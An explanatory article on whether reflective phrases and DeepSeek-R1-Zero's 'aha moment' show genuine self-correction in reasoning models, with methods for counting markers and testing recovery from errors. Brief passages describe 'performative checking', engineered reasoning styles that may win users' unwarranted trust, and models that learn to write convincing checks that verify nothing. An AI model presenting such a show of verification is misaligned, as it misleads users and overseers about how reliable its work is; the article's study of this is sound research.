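# Reflective phrases and the "aha moment" in reasoning models: how to tell whether they correct errors

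## Reasoning models and the "aha moment" claim

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. The working tends to contain phrases such as "wait", "let me double-check" and "that's wrong", which readers naturally take as signs that the model has noticed a mistake. In January 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such passages had appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero during training that rewarded little besides correct answers. They called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that the training had led the model to re-examine its own work. Other researchers have since disputed that interpretation, both for DeepSeek's model and for many later ones.

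### From base model to reasoning model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and appending it to the text. Developers first train the model on a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The result, before any further training, is a base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model given a mathematics problem may solve it or write a second problem, since both are plausible continuations of the text.

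From there, developers can use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL). In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate example responses. Instruction tuning uses instructions paired with helpful replies, while trace fine-tuning uses worked solutions written by another reasoning model. In RL, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Outcome-rewarded RL bases the reward on the final answer, and sometimes on the format, but not on the reasoning steps. It suits mathematics and programming because a short program can compare an answer with the reference solution or run code against test cases. Zero-RL is outcome-rewarded RL applied directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between.

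A reasoning model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. The trace is output that the network produces by computing each token in its layers, and outcome-rewarded RL does not require the trace to match that computation. A trace that contains an error but ends with the correct answer gets the same reward as one without errors.

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its settings in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work that *Nature* published that September. In each training step, the model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The responses to a question differ because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A rule then gives each response one reward for a correct final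 answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the required tags. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 responses to a question keep to the format and 4 reach the right answer. Each correct response then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, they all score 0 and GRPO has no basis for favoring one over another.

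The algorithm then changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. To limit the change, it caps how much a shift in any one response's probability can count toward the update, and it penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. The update applies to the whole response, so if a successful response contains "wait", the word becomes more probable in similar contexts whether or not it contributed to the success.

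### What DeepSeek reported

Training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero ran for 10,400 such steps. The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately left out any instruction to check or reflect, to see what would develop without it. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had put the final accuracy at 71.0%.

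The "aha" passage comes from an intermediate version of the model, which was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again to get a fourth-degree equation in x. After a gap in the printed excerpt, it writes the line that gave the phenomenon its name, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then proposes to re-evaluate the problem step by step, and the excerpt ends after it rewrites the original equation and squares it again.

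The algebra before the interruption is correct. A careful solver would still have reason to pause, because squaring introduces false solutions and only one root of the fourth-degree equation satisfies the original. But the excerpt ends before the model rejects any root or reaches an answer. It shows the model expressing doubt and starting a second attempt that follows the same path as the first. The printed example contains no correction, though one may well have followed, since DeepSeek's researchers cut parts of the response.

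In the *Nature* version, Guo and colleagues describe the aha moment as "a sudden increase in the use of the word 'wait'" during reflections. According to the supplementary material to *DeepSeek-R1*, three people each listed reflective words and merged their lists into ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose gradually over training to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The developers concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages of training.

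Only one of the ten words, "wait", rose suddenly, and it did so at about the time a training setting changed. DeepSeek limited each response to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then raised the limit to 65,536. In their methods section, Guo and colleagues credit this change with a substantial jump in both accuracy and response length at that step. The spikes in "wait" begin at almost the same point, but neither version of the paper connects the two. The main text describes the growth in thinking time as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", which is hard to reconcile with the methods section. This doesn't show that the longer limit caused the spikes, but a single training run with a change of settings so close to them is not enough to establish that the model's behavior changed spontaneously.

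DeepSeek's researchers concluded that, given the right incentives, a model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", including reflection, and that these strategies substantially improve its results. Their evidence for the improvement is that accuracy and reflective language rose together. Their weaker conclusion is that pretrained models already have great potential for reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and enough computing power unlock it. They add that self-verification and reflection "seemed to emerge organically". Most of the later argument is over whether training created these abilities or unlocked them.

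The claim is about R1-Zero, though people often quote it as if it also covered DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model released at the same time. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand rewritten traces before the reinforcement learning for R1. Human annotators and a language model had rewritten these from R1-Zero's output in a conversational first-person style, favoring traces that included reflection and verification. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. In the supplementary material, the developers state that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and acknowledge that they may win unwarranted trust from users. A "wait" in DeepSeek-R1, or in a smaller model fine-tuned on its traces, is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement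 learning produces on its own.

Reports of the same phenomenon in much smaller models followed within days and weeks. On 25 January 2025 Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in a post on their SimpleRL project, wrote that self-reflection had emerged in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model "after just a few training steps" on 8,000 problems, with an older algorithm in place of GRPO. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, claimed it for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, citing a response that breaks off with "But wait! I can think of something else." A behaviour that appears after so few steps may have been there from the start, and *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication that found self-reflection at epoch 0, the outset of training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching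 text, still retells DeepSeek's original account largely unchanged.

### Three readings of the phrases

DeepSeek's interpretation is that reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves. In this view, a model that seldom caught its mistakes before training catches them afterwards, and "wait" appears where it does so.

A competing interpretation is that reinforcement learning makes a behaviour the model already had more frequent. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote reflective passages before any reinforcement learning.

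The most skeptical reading is that the phrases are mostly stylistic. On this reading, the model writes "let me double-check" much as some people write "to be honest", and it would have reached the same answer without the phrase.

These readings are more compatible than they seem. Amplification concerns where the behaviour came from, while the charge of empty style concerns what it does. Reflective phrases may catch many errors even if the model learned them in pretraining, or none even if they first appeared during reinforcement learning. Showing that the base model already wrote "wait" weakens the idea that the habit originated in reinforcement learning, but doesn't show whether it helps correct errors.

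The evidence also supports different interpretations for different models. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of openly released models. In 18 zero-RL runs whose base models almost never wrote "wait", accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. The word remained almost absent in 17 of those runs, and no other common opener, such as "hmm" or "hold on", replaced it. For OLMo-3, an open model whose base already wrote "wait" about 5 times per 1,000 tokens, reinforcement learning raised the rate to nearly 13, which fits amplification.

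The remaining run of the 18, General-Reasoner, comes closest to DeepSeek's account. Its developers trained it from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and its use of "wait" rose from almost none to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly to open a self-correction. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, whose pretraining included extra reasoning data, but they cannot confirm it. The studies they review give mixed evidence on whether the phrases matter. Suppressing the marker words hurt RL-trained models little, but turning points in a trace do occur where measurements of the model's internal state indicate a change of belief.

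Higher accuracy does not prove that a model has learned to reflect. When Zhou and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to an instruction-tuned version of their image model, accuracy on a spatial-reasoning benchmark rose from 55.6% to 66.0%, while the reasoning traces shrank to about one generic sentence.

### A phrase, a check and a correction

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing reflection markers, checks and corrections. A reflection marker is a word or phrase that signals doubt, checking or a change of approach. A check is work whose result depends on whether the solution is right, such as redoing a sum another way or substituting an answer back into the equation. A correction replaces something wrong with something right.

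Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and first writes 398. This is a candidate answer, meaning any answer the model reaches in the trace before its final one. If the model then writes "Wait, let me double-check", that phrase is a marker. Working out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which add up to 408, is a check. Giving 408 as the final answer is a correction, and the whole episode is corrective reflection.

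The marker, the check and the correction can each occur without the others. "Wait, let me double-check. Yes, 398 is right" has the marker but no check. This is performative checking, text that looks like a check but would read the same whether or not the work was right. If the model had first written 408 and then gone through the sums, the check would have been real but the answer would not have changed. That is confirmatory reflection, which may have some value as a safeguard but corrects nothing. Correction can also happen with no marker. *Understanding Aha Moments* describes a replication in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never used the "wait, wait" style of the DeepSeek passage. A model can also reconsider a right answer and change it to a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the aha moment as the emergence of an ability to reconsider earlier text,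 often signalled by "wait" or "alternatively". Establishing that ability takes experiments, which is harder than counting those words.

For any given model, someone judging the claim has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. How often does the model write reflection markers, and does the count hold up once one allows for longer responses and for words such as "but" that have many other uses?
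2. Did the model already write them, or already check its work, before reinforcement learning began?
3. If the phrases became more or less frequent during training, which feature of the training explains the change?
4. When the model reflects after reaching a candidate answer, how often does the answer change, and how often for the better?
5. When it changes direction in the middle of a solution, was the abandoned approach actually failing?
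6. Does accuracy fall when an experimenter deletes the phrases, or rise when an experimenter inserts them?
7. If an experimenter plants an error in the trace, does the model find it, and does the final answer depend on the steps that look like checking?
8. Do the phrases coincide with a change in the model's internal state, or does that state already settle on an answer before the doubt appears in the text?
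9. If developers reward the model for checking itself, does it catch more errors, and how would they notice if it had only learned to write convincing checks?

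## Counting reflective phrases

The simplest test is to count how often reflection markers occur in a model's traces. It needs only sampled outputs, so anyone can run it on a released model, and DeepSeek's main evidence for the aha moment was a count of this kind. Researchers pick a list of words, sample responses to a fixed set of problems, count the matches and divide by some measure of how much the model wrote. A different choice at any of these steps can make a steep rise in the measured frequency disappear.

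### Which words to count

DeepSeek's list of ten contains "but", "however" and "check", which occur in almost any mathematical argument. In *SRPO*, a report on reinforcement learning at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted their phrases into rechecking ("recheck", "rethink", "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe", "aha") and exploration ("another way", "another method", "hold on"). In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tracked only "wait", because it was the most common marker in the DeepSeek-R1 family and was clearly linked to reflection.

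A one-word list may suit that family but miss reflection elsewhere. In the example of reflection that Zhu and colleagues print from a base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the marker is "Reconsider". The same response ends by giving 2 as the first term of a number sequence that starts at 504, so correctly identifying reflective language does not show whether the solution worked.

Long lists have the opposite fault. Kou and colleagues report that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, an Nvidia model fine-tuned on DeepSeek traces, writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, while it opens sentences with "but" about 98 times and with "perhaps" about 28 times. It would score close to zero on a count of "wait" and very high on the Kuaishou list.

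The choice of list also affects trends within a single model. Kou and colleagues applied several lists to the same outputs of OLMo-3 RL-Zero, the Allen Institute for AI's zero-RL version of OLMo-3. Between the base and the final model, the rate of DeepSeek's ten words rose 1.9-fold and that of "wait" alone rose 2.5-fold. The rate of the seven keywords from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of zero-RL on ten base models, rose 5.6-fold. In OLMo-3 Think, which had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the rate of DeepSeek's words stayed flat while that of the seven keywords rose by about a third.

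Counting even a single word requires deciding which spellings to include. Models tokenize "Wait," and "wait" differently, so Kou and colleagues search the decoded text and accept every spelling. During the OLMo-3 run, the share of occurrences written "Wait,", with a capital and a comma, fell from 88.9% to 37.5% as the model used more forms such as "Wait no". Over the same period, the rate of the word in any spelling rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. Someone searching only for "Wait," would have found about 4.4 per 1,000 tokens at the start and 4.7 at the end, and so would have missed most of the increase.

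Some matches are not reflection. Human annotators judged 2 of 27 uses of "wait" from an early pretraining stage of OLMo-3 to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from mid-training. Kou and colleagues found seven matches in 1.5 million tokens of output from a Mistral model after zero-RL. Most were inside garbled text, and the few real ones were all "But wait!" written after the model had given its final answer.

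### Units and response length

A raw count grows with the amount of text. DeepSeek's researchers did not divide their counts by response length, so the rise in the count of their ten words may be due only to longer responses.

Longer responses have more room for reflective phrases, so the phrases are usually counted per 1,000 tokens. On one MATH-500 problem, the OLMo-3 base wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, an intermediate RL-Zero checkpoint (saved partway through training) wrote it 16 times in 2,022, and the final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764. All three solved the problem. The rates are 4.6, 7.9 and 13.0 per 1,000 tokens, so length explains little of the increase here. The base used the word to question its work, as in "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also used it to restate a value that was already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

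A count per response measures how many markers a reader meets in one answer, so it naturally rises with length. The share of responses with at least one marker, which Zhang and colleagues use, also rises with length, though less obviously. Suppose markers occur at random at a constant rate of *r* per 1,000 tokens. A response of *L* thousand tokens then contains at least one with probability 1 − e^(−*rL*). At a rate of 0.5, that is 22% for responses of 500 tokens, 63% for 2,000 and 92% for 5,000. The share can therefore quadruple because responses get longer, even if the model uses markers at the same rate.

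The choice of unit does not always matter. Kou and colleagues got the same ordering of models and checkpoints whether they computed rates per token, per word or per response, though they could establish this only by computing all three.

### Temperature and cut-off responses

Temperature controls how strongly the software favors the most probable next token. A low value makes the text more predictable, and at zero (greedy decoding) the model always writes the most probable token. Kou and colleagues measured the rise from 4.9 to 12.4 in OLMo-3 RL-Zero at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.6, a common setting for reasoning models, the base model wrote "wait" 5.1 times per 1,000 tokens and the final model 76.5 times. The increase between the same two models was therefore 2.5-fold at 1.0 and 15-fold at 0.6, where about one in thirteen of the final model's tokens was "wait".

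Some of that excess probably comes from responses in which the model falls into a repeating pattern and keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. A loop that contains "wait" can add hundreds of occurrences without any reflection. At temperature 0.6, 29.1% of the final model's responses reached the limit, against 17.8% of the base's. Kou and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and low temperature does not always have this effect. After 400 steps of the same run, greedy decoding gave a 1.55-fold increase over the base, almost the same as the 1.58-fold increase at temperature 1.0.

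For this reason, a count needs separate figures for finished responses and for all responses. In Qwen3.5-4B, a recent small model from Alibaba, post-training (everything done to the model after pretraining) raised the rate of "wait" from 1.15 to 3.82 per 1,000 tokens across all responses, but only from 1.18 to 1.68 among finished ones.

The cap also affects the measured rate. Kou and colleagues measured the same model under three caps and found rates of 6.8 to 9.1 per 1,000 tokens over all responses, but 6.3 to 7.5 among finished ones. In another of their runs, after 400 steps of GRPO from the OLMo-3 base, the rate was 0.97 times its starting value over all responses but 1.13 times among finished ones. Only the first figure met their preset criterion for "no amplification", so they recorded the result as undetermined.

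Dropping unfinished responses also removes the problems on which the model struggled most, so it is not a complete solution. Zeng and colleagues therefore report both the clip ratio, which is the share of responses that hit the length limit, and the average length of the responses that stopped normally. The clip ratio stayed below 5% for most of their models. It was high for Mistral-7B, whose long responses were incoherent text in several languages.

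The rate of "wait" also depends on the problems and the prompt. Among finished responses, OLMo-3 RL-Zero wrote "wait" 17.1 times per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 7.4 times on the much harder 2024 AIME competition. On science questions with five worked examples in the prompt, it wrote the word 0.2 times. If each "wait" marked a mistake the model had noticed, one would expect more of them on the harder problems. Chance also affects the rate when the word is rare. For General-Reasoner, the one zero-RL model that clearly acquired the word, the rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 depending on the random seed and temperature.

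### Asking a language model to label the behaviour

Counting reflective phrases misses any check that a model makes without using one. Zeng and colleagues argue that keywords correlate only weakly with reflection and verification, and they instead had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the responses. It labelled four behaviours: backtracking (abandoning an approach), verification, setting subgoals and enumerating cases. For a set of olympiad problems, they reported the share of responses that contained each behaviour during training.

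This method finds reflection that a word count misses. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% of responses. Kou and colleagues found "wait" seven times in 1.5 million tokens from the same model, though on different problems. In Zeng and colleagues' example, the trained model substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it fails and writes "let's try another possibility" before reaching the right answer. A search for "wait" would not have found this corrective reflection.

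This measure is still a share of responses, so length remains a concern. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, while the shares of its responses that used enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold. Zeng and colleagues interpret the parallel growth as a change in how the model reasons, but longer responses also have more room for at least one check. The share does not always rise with length. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models wrote longer responses with hardly any change in behaviour, although their shares were high from the start.

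A labelling model can also be wrong, and its errors can differ from one checkpoint to the next. Kou and colleagues checked for this in a blind audit of 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base and a late RL-Zero checkpoint. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed whether it revised anything, without seeing a suggested answer. A revision meant changing a value stated earlier, negating an earlier statement or restarting a derivation. Two language models labelled the same sentences, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the models' full output.

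| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions, base | Revisions, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| First judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge's labels showed revisions halving during reinforcement learning, while the panel's showed them rising about twelvefold. The judge's agreement with the panel on individual sentences had looked acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.64, against 0.71 for the second judge. An error rate that stays the same across checkpoints can flatten a trend but cannot reverse it. This judge's errors, however, were concentrated in the base model's text, where it marked revisions that the panel did not, and an overall agreement score would not have shown that.

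The audit is small, and the panel's figure for the late checkpoint has a 95% interval from 4.4% to 36.0%. The annotators settled on labels together, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed. Both judges were open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their results don't give an error rate for the GPT-4o labels in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, but they show why such labels need checking against human ones at each checkpoint. On a separate set of 40 passages, the first judge found only 26.8% of the revisions that the panel had marked.

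### From a count to a claim of self-correction

Researchers often treat a rising count of reflective phrases as proof that a model corrects itself. Zhang and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and called any response with at least one of their chosen phrases an "aha response". The phrases became more frequent during training, and they concluded that this "demonstrates that the model develops 'self-verification' ability".

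Longer responses could produce the same rise, and so could more frequent use of "but" and "maybe". Kou and colleagues found only 4 uses of "wait" in 2.4 million tokens from another zero-RL model with the same base, so "but" and "maybe" may account for much of the hesitation group's count. Zhang and colleagues give stronger evidence in individual cases, including one in which the model solves a mathematics problem and then writes a program to verify the result. Such cases show that the model sometimes checks its work, but the phrase count doesn't show how often it does so or how often a check changes a wrong answer.

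Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) make the same inference in *Reflective Recovery*, a study of supervised fine-tuning. They cut failed solutions off halfway, had the model continue from that point several times, and trained on the continuations that reached the right answer. They compared the resulting model with one fine-tuned only on solutions that were correct from the start. On AIME 2024, their model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times against 60 for the comparison model, and "reconsider" 66 times against 29. Phrases such as "let me double-check" were about equally common in both. From these counts, they inferred that their model can monitor its reasoning and recover from errors.

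Their choice of phrases is better than most, since "I was wrong" is at least worded as a correction, while "let me double-check" only introduces a check. But the training data consisted of continuations from failed attempts, which are likely to contain such admissions, so the model may simply have copied the wording. A model that made more mistakes would also have more occasion to write "I was wrong". The counts are raw totals, not adjusted for length, and a difference of 28 occurrences could come from a handful of repetitive responses. The accuracy gain on AIME 2024 was modest, from 54.3% to 56.7% in the main comparison, which used a somewhat smaller training set. Attributing that gain to recovery would require checking whether, in responses containing "I was wrong", the answer was wrong before the phrase and right after it.

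### A protocol for counting

A count that other researchers can reproduce and compare needs the following:

1. Fix the word list before looking at the outputs and publish it. Give "wait" its own figure, and keep "but", "however" and "maybe" apart from phrases that state a doubt.
2. Search the decoded text in every spelling. Read a random sample of the matches from each model and report how many are reflective.
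3. Use the same problems, prompt, temperature and length limit for the models under comparison. Repeat the count with several random seeds and at a second temperature.
4. Report the rate per 1,000 tokens together with the average response length, for all responses and for finished ones, and state what share hit the limit.
5. Compute the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, as Kou and colleagues do. Occurrences cluster, and 36 uses of "wait" in one response are not 36 independent observations.
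6. If a language model labels the behaviour, have people label a blind sample from every checkpoint, and report the labelling model's errors for each one separately.
7. Describe the result as a frequency of phrases or labelled behaviours. A claim about correction needs the answers before and after each one.

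## Checking what the model wrote before reinforcement learning

Counting reflective phrases only after training isn't enough to tell whether reinforcement learning produced them. Researchers also need to measure the base model, either by counting the reflective phrases it writes on its own or by testing whether it can recover from a mistake. A model may do one without the other, and much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from measuring different things.

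### Reflective phrases at the start of training

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's report, Liu, Chen and colleagues at Sea AI Lab looked for reflection in models that had had no reinforcement learning. For *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), they tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama-3.x families. They put each question into a template, a fixed text that steers a base model towards answering the question instead of continuing it. They tried two templates and kept whichever each model followed better. One was R1-Zero's. The other, from the SimpleRL project, was a chat layout with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Neither template included an instruction to check the work.

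They then drew 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, taking equal numbers from each of its five difficulty levels. Each model answered every question eight times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 responses per model. The researchers searched these for reflective phrases and had people verify the list. They left out "wait" because base models also write it in text that has drifted away from the problem.

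Every model family except Llama-3.x produced reflective phrases. The Qwen models wrote "rethink", "recheck" and "try again", Rho-Math wrote "re-evaluate" and "check again", and DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again". The phrases tended to be more frequent at higher temperatures, and the Qwen2.5 models used them most. Most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero had started from Qwen2.5, so the models that seemed to learn reflection in those projects already showed some of it before reinforcement learning.

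Zeng and colleagues had reported in the SimpleRL post that self-reflection emerged after a few training steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the question from that post's example to Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning, and the model corrected itself. This one response shows that the model could correct itself before this training, but not how often it did. Liu, Chen and colleagues concluded that there may be no aha moment in this kind of training, since self-reflection patterns are already present at "epoch 0".

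### Superficial self-reflection

The Sea AI Lab researchers then asked whether the reflection helped. Reading responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found four patterns. Sometimes the model double-checked a correct answer and confirmed it, and sometimes it corrected a wrong one. In other responses it introduced an error into a correct answer, as when it found x = 12 and then added the wrong value x = 4. In the last pattern, it kept reflecting and never gave a valid answer.

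Liu and colleagues introduced the term "superficial self-reflection" for reflection that does not lead to an improved solution. They applied it to two of their four patterns, reflection that introduces an error and reflection that repeats endlessly. Confirming a correct answer also fits their definition, but they did not call it superficial. Their patterns also omit a common possibility, reflection that confirms a wrong answer. Anyone who reports a rate of superficial self-reflection therefore has to state which of these cases it includes.

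For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they counted the reflective phrases in correct and incorrect responses. Most were in incorrect responses, and the researchers concluded that base models are prone to superficial reflection. But this model gets most of its answers wrong anyway, scoring 33.0% on MATH-500 with the same chat template in the group's later work. If it used the phrases equally often in correct and incorrect responses of similar length, about two thirds would be in the incorrect ones. The result shows that reflective phrases in this model don't indicate a correct answer, but it can't show whether reflecting made the answers better or worse. That requires comparing responses to the same question with and without reflection.

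The pilot study suggests that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. If so, the training plays a substantial role even though the reflective phrases appeared before it.

### DeepSeek-V3-Base

The pilot study did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that mattered most for DeepSeek's claim because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), the same group ran that model on 500 MATH questions with the R1-Zero template.

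DeepSeek-V3-Base is also a cleaner test than the Qwen models. When the researchers gave the models questions without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer and tended to continue the text instead. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included questions joined to answers, and the developers of Qwen2.5-Math did use question-and-answer pairs from a chat model in pretraining. Reflection in a Qwen base model could therefore come from assistant-style training data. That explanation is less likely for DeepSeek-V3-Base because it behaves so little like an assistant.

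To find reflection, the researchers searched the responses for 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "verify again", and also had GPT-4o-mini read the responses. They counted only cases that both methods identified, because each made mistakes. The phrase search flagged a response that planned to try one value after another and "check again" each time. GPT-4o-mini flagged one that merely stepped from 496 down to 492 in search of a multiple of 3. With the new list, Llama models often wrote "think again", although the pilot study had found no reflective phrases in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama exception therefore depended at least partly on which phrases the researchers counted.

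The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "a decent amount of self-reflections". It counted a question if at least one of the model's eight responses contained reflection. The test establishes that the base model reflects, but this measure exaggerates how often, since a model that reflected at random in 5% of its responses would do so at least once on about 34% of the questions.

The printed examples also vary in quality. One question involves a sum whose terms begin with 1/(sin 45° sin 46°). The model misreads it as pairing 45° with 47°, and later writes "Aha! I can use this" to introduce another identity, without noticing the misreading. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gives a correct formula for the number of elements in the first *n* rows, which simplifies to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The printed excerpt contains no wrong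 value before the "Wait", so even here the model is starting over, not correcting an error. These passages resemble DeepSeek's famous one closely enough to show that the style preceded reinforcement learning, but they are little evidence of how often the base model caught its own mistakes, which nobody has measured.

The group ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found reflection more often than in its base model, which supports the idea that training amplifies reflection. For each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. In nearly half of these comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is better evidence than the count in the pilot study because it holds the question fixed, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of reflecting. A model may reflect mainly in attempts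 that are already going badly, which would lower the accuracy of the reflective group. The researchers add that reflection might help a model explore during training even if it brings no gain afterwards.

### Recovering from errors during pretraining

Reflective phrases in a base model's output are indirect evidence that it can correct itself. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested this ability directly by giving models reasoning that contained errors and measuring whether they still reached the right answer. They used 40 pretraining checkpoints from OLMo-2, an earlier open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

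Essential AI used six datasets: one of verbal and logical puzzles, two about predicting the inputs or outputs of short programs, two versions of the GSM8K word problems, and one of trivia questions. In the first experiment, the flawed reasoning came from another source. For the puzzles, programs and word problems, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o slightly altered a correct solution so that it led to a wrong answer. Essential AI then added "Wait," to the end and had the checkpoint continue. It calls recovery from such errors situational-reflection. The second experiment tested self-reflection, in which the checkpoint continued from its own failed attempt, again followed by "Wait,". To keep the comparison fair, this experiment used only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong.

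Across the 240 combinations of six datasets and 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint recovered at least once from errors planted by another source in 231 and from its own errors in 154. This is a low bar, since a checkpoint could qualify on the altered GSM8K set by solving just one of its 9,070 problems.

The trends are more informative. In the first experiment, accuracy rose with the computing power used for pretraining. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of computing power averaged 0.76 over the six datasets, where 1 is a perfect straight line. In the second experiment, the same correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 and averaged about 0.36. But the share of responses in which the model explicitly acknowledged its own error rose more steadily, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.88. Essential AI's researchers infer that models learn to point out their errors before they learn to fix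 them. If so, one would expect superficial reflection from a base model.

The study used DeepSeek-V3 to identify responses that openly acknowledged an error, and checked its labels against human ones on three of the datasets. The acknowledgements it reported were correct 95% to 100% of the time, but it found only 61% to 76% of the acknowledgements that people had marked, so the study probably understates how often the models acknowledged errors.

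Their other category, implicit reflection, needs more caution. The researchers count any correct answer given after flawed reasoning as reflection, even if the response shows no sign of reflecting. A model that solved the problem from scratch without using the flawed solution would qualify, and so would one that had memorized the answer to a trivia question. Accuracy on altered problems also rises as a model gets better at the subject, because it can't repair a solution to a problem it can't solve. Part of the trend may therefore be due to general ability.

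A further experiment on one version of GSM8K examined what "Wait," contributed. The researchers compared it with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with nothing added, models increasingly recovered as pretraining went on. Adding "Wait," raised accuracy substantially, though not as far as the explicit admission did. The three results fit a simple formula:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *M* + (1 − *e*) × *N*

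Here *e* is the share of responses after "Wait," that acknowledge an error, *M* is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and *N* is the share of correct answers without any acknowledgement when nothing is added. Suppose a checkpoint acknowledges an error in 40% of its responses, *M* is 60% and *N* is 10%. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. When "Wait," leads the model to acknowledge an error, it does about as well as if it had been told of the mistake. Otherwise, it does about as well as if the word had not been added. Essential AI says this establishes that explicit reflection causes the improvement. The effect of "Wait," on accuracy is causal because the experimenters controlled whether it was added, but they did not control whether a response acknowledged an error, so the evidence for that part of the explanation is how well the formula fits.

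Pretraining thus gave these models some ability to recover from errors, and this ability appeared early. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 38 billion tokens continued one altered solution with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number." In most of these tests, however, the experimenters supplied the "wait", and a model that corrects errors when given the word may seldom write it unprompted.

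### Where the word "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues counted a model as using "wait" if it wrote the word at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, and they grouped the models by how their developers had trained them.

| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base that does not write it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base that does not write it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
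| Post-training, where the base already used the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
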